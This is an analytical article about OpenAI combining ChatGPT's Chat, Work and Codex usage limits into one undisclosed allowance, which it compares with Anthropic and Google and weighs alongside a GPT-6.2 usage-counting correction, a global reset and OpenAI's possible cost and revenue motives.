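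On the Business plan, the company buys the credits. OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business* says that a seat's included usage covers reasoning models, among other features, and that workspace credits can pay for further eligible use. Administrators can have the balance refill automatically and can set monthly limits on credit use. So when the sales manager's allowance runs out halfway through her slides, her employer's settings and her plan both affect whether she can continue.

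### How Anthropic and Google measure use

Subscribers to OpenAI's rival Anthropic have long had one budget for Claude and its coding agent, Claude Code, according to Vogt. Cornelißen writes that Anthropic merged chat and Cowork in September, the same step OpenAI took. Because the shared budget came before that interface change, Anthropic's example shows that a company can pool its limits without merging its tabs, and OpenAI could have done the same.

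In May 2026 Google dropped fixed daily limits for its Gemini assistant and began measuring the computing power each request uses. Under the old system, Vogt says, subscribers to Google's Pro plan got about 100 prompts a day with the strongest model. Someone who had sent 60 prompts, long or short, knew that about 40 were left. Measuring computing power reflects Google's costs better, but users can't keep count of it in their heads.

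| Company | What it measures | What it discloses about size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tokens, with more use for advanced models and complex tasks | Before the October increases, Pro 100 and Pro 200 had 5 and 20 times the Plus allowance for Work and Codex |
| Anthropic | One budget for Claude and Claude Code | Pro has at least 5 times the free allowance, and Max has 5 or 20 times the Pro allowance |
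| Google | Computing power | Pro has 4 times the free allowance |

None of the three companies gives an actual amount. Vogt compares this to a phone plan whose provider won't say how much data it includes, shows only a percentage bar and promises that most customers won't run out. He gives Google and Anthropic some credit for publishing multiples. OpenAI has published them too, but only for Work and Codex, and it hasn't said whether they will apply to the shared allowance.

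Multiples help people compare plans from one company. By Anthropic's figures, for example, the larger Max plan has at least 100 times the free allowance. But people can't use a multiple to judge whether a plan will cover a week's work, because the company can change the base amount without changing the multiple. Multiples may also be less exact than they sound, as FinOps LLM found with Anthropic's "20x" plan.

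## Objections to the shared allowance, OpenAI's replies and early use

Subscribers and commentators began objecting to the shared allowance in early November, a month before it was due and before they knew how big it would be, so their complaints were mostly predictions. Some came from journalists who gave their names and reasons. Others were short posts on X and Reddit, and reporters may have picked the angry posts. Nobody appears to have surveyed subscribers, so it is unclear how many shared these fears.

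### Losing the separate Chat budget

In *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, a TechRadar opinion piece of 3 November, Eric Hal Schwartz complained that although subscribers will be able to start complicated projects from an ordinary conversation, the projects and the conversations will use the same resources. He suspected that "plenty of paying customers" would dislike the trade-off. AiSeek's news summary *OpenAI combines Chat and Work limits for a small group* (2026) reports that some subscribers worry more specifically about getting less access to advanced reasoning models for the same price.

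The separate Chat allowance was valuable to Pro subscribers. In September, Notebookcheck reported that the $100 plan included 50 GPT-6 Astra messages a week in Chat and the $200 plan included 200. These were separate from Work and Codex usage, so a programmer on the $100 plan who had used up the week's Codex allowance could still ask OpenAI's best model 50 hard questions. OpenAI has not said whether those messages will move into the shared allowance.

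Separate allowances also limited the damage when an agent went wrong. Failed Codex tasks use up allowance just as successful ones do, but until December they did not count against a user's allowance for reasoning questions in Chat.

In early November, OpenAI said on its help page that it expected that, under the shared allowance, "most users won't need to wait for their usage to reset more often" than before. On 25 November, a spokesperson repeated this to TechCrunch but added that a small fraction of the heaviest users may hit their limits sooner, as Sunil reports.

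Both statements can be true, although the newer one sounds like a retreat. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 subscribers, 900 might never reach a limit under either system, 70 might reach one about as often as before, and 30 might now reach one sooner. OpenAI would then be right about most users, but the 30 would still have a valid complaint.

The two statements are also about different things. Suppose a subscriber's allowance resets every Monday morning, and she used to run out on Saturday morning but now runs out on Thursday morning. She waits four days for the reset instead of two, but still only once a week, so OpenAI's early November forecast could hold even for her.

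The spokesperson's addition also implies that the shared allowance is probably smaller than the two old budgets combined, at least on some plans. If it were as large as that sum, and OpenAI counted usage in the same way, nobody should reach the weekly limit sooner. OpenAI has not said how small the "small fraction" is, or how much someone has to use to be among the heaviest users.

The spokesperson told those people that they can keep using Instant after the allowance runs out, and that OpenAI will continue working on efficiency so that plans allow more use. Instant is a poor substitute for someone who chose a reasoning model because the question was hard. Greater efficiency would help more, provided OpenAI doesn't cut allowances as its models improve. It had planned such a cut for the $200 plan in October.

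### An allowance of unknown size

Vogt, a Swiss journalist, called the new system a "Blindflug", or blind flight. He accepts that agents need more computing power than chat and that companies pass on the cost, but he objects that customers cannot find out how much they get for their money. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, adds that not knowing this makes budgeting difficult for companies that pay for many seats.

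OpenAI pointed to the Usage page, where subscribers can see how much of their allowance is left and when it resets. It also said it was preparing carefully "to help prevent disruption to your workflows". It did not explain in either reply why it keeps the size of the allowance secret.

OpenAI could publish a weekly range of messages for each model, however wide, as it already does in its five-hour estimates. This would avoid the reasonable objection to publishing a single number of tokens, which is that a token from a large model uses more of the allowance than a token from a small one. OpenAI also benefits from keeping the number secret because it can change the allowance without anyone being able to prove it, though that may not be its reason.

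This objection is the best supported because it doesn't depend on a guess about December. Customers didn't know the size of the shared allowance when Vogt wrote on 2 November, and they still didn't a month later.

### From a fixed price to a meter

Vogt also argues that a fixed-price subscription is gradually turning into usage-based pricing. Once ChatGPT can carry out tasks from any conversation, people will ask more of it, and the tasks will become more complex and use more of the allowance. When people check how much is left, they will find credits for sale on the same page.

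OpenAI does not appear to have answered this argument. The obvious reply is that a Plus subscriber who never buys credits still pays $20 a month, however much she asks for. If she uses up her allowance, she has to wait, whereas a customer on a metered plan would get a larger bill. Instant also stays unlimited, so part of the subscription works as it did before.

OpenAI has metered Work and Codex since July. In December it will extend metering to reasoning in Chat, where, as Keverenge points out, it will count tokens instead of messages. Vogt is therefore right about the direction, but most individual subscribers' bills do not yet rise with use. Companies that let their credits refill automatically are closer to that, because a busy month can cost them more without anyone deciding to spend more.

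The meter may also change how people behave before they reach a limit. A subscriber with a generous message limit can ask a reasoning model an idle question, such as why medieval painters drew such strange cats. If she sees a percentage fall as she uses the model, she may skip the question to save her allowance for work. That would be a loss even if she ended every week with half her allowance unused, and OpenAI's figures on how often people wait for resets would not measure it.

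### Leaving for a rival

The subtitle of Schwartz's article suggests that the change could make ChatGPT less appealing to everyday subscribers, and the X user who accused OpenAI of "killing" the subscription's only valuable feature agreed. It is unclear whether such users will leave, because angry customers often stay and there are no public figures on cancellations linked to the shared allowance.

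Subscribers who object to OpenAI's undisclosed allowance would have trouble avoiding the problem by switching, because Anthropic and Google don't publish the actual size of their allowances either. One of them might still offer a better deal, but a subscriber would have to pay for a month to find out.

The heaviest users have the most reason to leave, but they probably cost OpenAI more than they pay, so losing them might not hurt it in narrow financial terms. However, many are programmers who influence what their employers buy, and OpenAI has treated their complaints as important. In October it canceled the planned cut to the $200 plan the day before it was due.

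OpenAI is also offering more use to attract new customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Sets Global Reset for ChatGPT Work and Codex Usage Limits*, reports that Business workspaces created by 30 November get double the included usage for every type of seat through 31 December. Companies that signed up for that offer will not work under their normal allowance until January.

### The GPT-6.2 counting error

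While subscribers waited for the shared allowance, many received a four-sentence email about a different change. According to Gupta, it arrived at about 3 a.m. UTC on 25 November with the subject line "An update to Codex usage". OpenAI wrote that some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in Codex had "used less of your allowance than intended, including in Ultrafast mode". It said that it had corrected the count, so people might reach their limits sooner, and that subscription prices were not changing.

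That last sentence was true but unhelpful, because OpenAI had given no figures and readers knew only that the same money would now buy less. Gupta describes someone in Britain who had used donated money to buy a £500 Pro plan. The next weekly reset was four days away, and the subscriber now expected "substantially lower usage", probably on the cheaper Sol. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, shared the email on X with the caption "Happy Thanksgiving".

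By 26 November, Thibault Sottiaux had supplied the missing figures, saying people would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol. OpenAI would not charge anyone for the accidental discount they had received since the models arrived on 17 November, and the error had not affected other models.

The email mentioned only Codex, but Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* that the correction also applies to Work. OpenAI said that casual chat users should notice little difference.

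As an apology, OpenAI gave Go, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers one banked reset. Business users also got free use of Fast mode until the end of the year, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (2026), which relays a report by The Decoder.

OpenAI maintains that the new models are still a better deal than the ones they replaced. According to the same report, Sottiaux said that even after the correction, an allowance lasts longer with GPT-6.2 than with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026), he explains that the new models produce better results with fewer output tokens. If so, a subscriber should get more done in December than in early November, though less than in the week of the discount. The correction still felt like a cut because people tend to compare their usage with the previous week's.

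The episode also strengthens the case for publishing the allowance. OpenAI charged too little for eight days, and subscribers who saw only a percentage had no good way to notice. An overcharge would have been just as hard for them to detect.

### Separating the causes of faster drain

Someone whose allowance ran out early at the start of December could blame several changes:

| Date | Change | Effect on the allowance |
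|---|---|---|
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in Work and Codex, with the counting error | Lasts longer than OpenAI intended |
| 23 November | GPT-6.2 Sol arrives in Chat for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise | None while Chat has a separate limit |
| 25 November | OpenAI announces the corrected count | Runs out sooner with the two GPT-6.2 models |
| 2 December | OpenAI is due to reset paid Work and Codex accounts | Returns to 100% |
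| December, exact day unannounced | Reasoning in Chat joins the shared allowance | Runs out sooner for people who use both |

The Pro test of the merged experience also began on 24 November, the day before the email. Within about 48 hours, subscribers could read that OpenAI was merging Chat and Work, that it had been undercounting Codex, and that heavy users might hit their limits sooner. Many understandably took this for a single change.

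A careful user can separate some of the causes. The counting error did not affect GPT-6 Astra, so if the same Codex tasks with that model now use more of the allowance, the correction is not the cause. For someone who uses Codex with GPT-6.2 but never uses a reasoning model in Chat, the shared allowance adds nothing new to count, so the correction is the likelier cause, although she can't rule out that OpenAI has also made the allowance smaller. If the percentage falls after an afternoon of reasoning questions in Chat, with no agent running anywhere else, the shared allowance has probably reached the user's account.

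Few online complaints include that much detail. Complaints of fast drain also long predate both changes, going back at least to the Codex forum thread from the GPT-5.5 period.

### A quarter of the limit in seven minutes

The best-known early report comes from a Reddit user who said they were "already down 25% in seven minutes". TechRadar quoted this in the headline of a 1 December article about Plus subscribers. The figure refers to the five-hour limit, not the weekly one. At that pace, the user would have reached it in 28 minutes and then waited more than four and a half hours for the next window.

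An agent could also have used a quarter of the limit in seven minutes in October. OpenAI estimates that Plus covers between 5 and 45 GPT-6 Astra messages in five hours, so a quarter of the limit is between about one large message and 11 small ones. An agent can easily work for seven minutes on a large one. According to AiSeek, Decrypt also drew attention to the low end of OpenAI's range. OpenAI made those estimates before GPT-6.2, and the counting correction could raise the percentage further.

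TechRadar blames the faster drain mainly on the new way of counting GPT-6.2, and partly on the shared allowance. For this user, the counting change is the better explanation. A shared allowance makes the percentage fall faster only if the person also uses reasoning models in Chat, and ordinary questions would have to be very long to use a quarter of the limit in seven minutes. One demanding agent task, possibly in Fast mode, fits the description better. The model and the task are unknown, so the cause remains uncertain.

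### The December reset

On 1 December, Sottiaux announced on X that OpenAI would reset the Work and Codex allowances of paid accounts worldwide at about 4 p.m. Pacific time the next day. Faisal lists Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise as the eligible plans, which leaves out Go. OpenAI warns on its help page that a "global" reset does not necessarily cover every account or limit.

Like earlier resets, this one was worth most to subscribers who had used up their allowance early in their week and almost nothing to those whose week had just begun.

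Work and Codex have shared an allowance since July, and in December reasoning in Chat joins it. Faisal, however, presents the reset as a fresh start while OpenAI moves Work and Codex to one pool. Sottiaux's announcement, as Faisal describes it, covered only Work and Codex. This may be because the old arrangement still applied to most people on 1 December, or just because OpenAI refers to the allowance that way out of habit.

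The reset will also make the first week of December a bad time to judge the new system. Many people started that week with their allowance refilled early, and some had a banked reset as well. If complaints fall, the extra allowance may be the reason. A fairer test would be an ordinary week in January, after the Business promotions have ended and most of the banked resets are gone.

### Simpler design, scarce computing or revenue

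OpenAI's one stated reason for the shared allowance is that it is bringing Work's abilities into the main ChatGPT experience. This makes sense, because if a conversation can turn into a task halfway through, separate allowances would force OpenAI to decide which one each message counts against, and users would have to learn the rule. Work already shared its allowance with Codex, so the combined allowance covers Codex too.

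But the design argument doesn't settle how large the allowance should be. OpenAI could have pooled the budgets and made the shared allowance large enough to cover everything people were entitled to before. It could also have reserved a small part for reasoning questions, so that a runaway agent couldn't use up the whole allowance.

When OpenAI restored the five-hour cap on Plus in August, Sottiaux said the cap would help manage computing resources, Android Authority reported. OpenAI has not given that reason for the shared allowance, but commentators have. Sunil connects the change with rising infrastructure costs and growing demand across the industry, and 凤凰网 notes that Work may use more tokens than ordinary chat and so cost OpenAI more. A shared allowance would help by lowering the maximum that any one subscriber can use in a week.

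Some of OpenAI's behavior doesn't fit this explanation well. It doubled most Pro allowances at the end of October, gave out banked resets in November and announced a worldwide reset in December. A company desperately short of computing power would be unlikely to do that, but it might make sense for a company that has enough most of the time and worries about its heaviest users at peak hours.

Critics infer that OpenAI's motive was revenue, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Its finances do give it a reason to seek more. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent roughly two dollars for each one it earned. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized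 revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. OpenAI, however, says it is "rapidly growing".

Subscribers who run out can buy credits or a larger plan, so a tighter allowance could bring in money. But if OpenAI is right that only a small fraction of its heaviest users will reach their limits sooner, selling them credits will not close a gap of that size. Limiting their use might save more. At the rate FinOps LLM estimated, a Plus subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses the full Codex allowance every week gets usage that would cost about $290 a month at developer prices. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than those prices, but the comparison shows how much the value of heavy use can exceed a fixed subscription price.

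OpenAI most plausibly wanted one allowance because it was merging Chat and Work into one experience. The cost of serving heavy users is probably why it never promised to make that allowance as large as the two it replaces.
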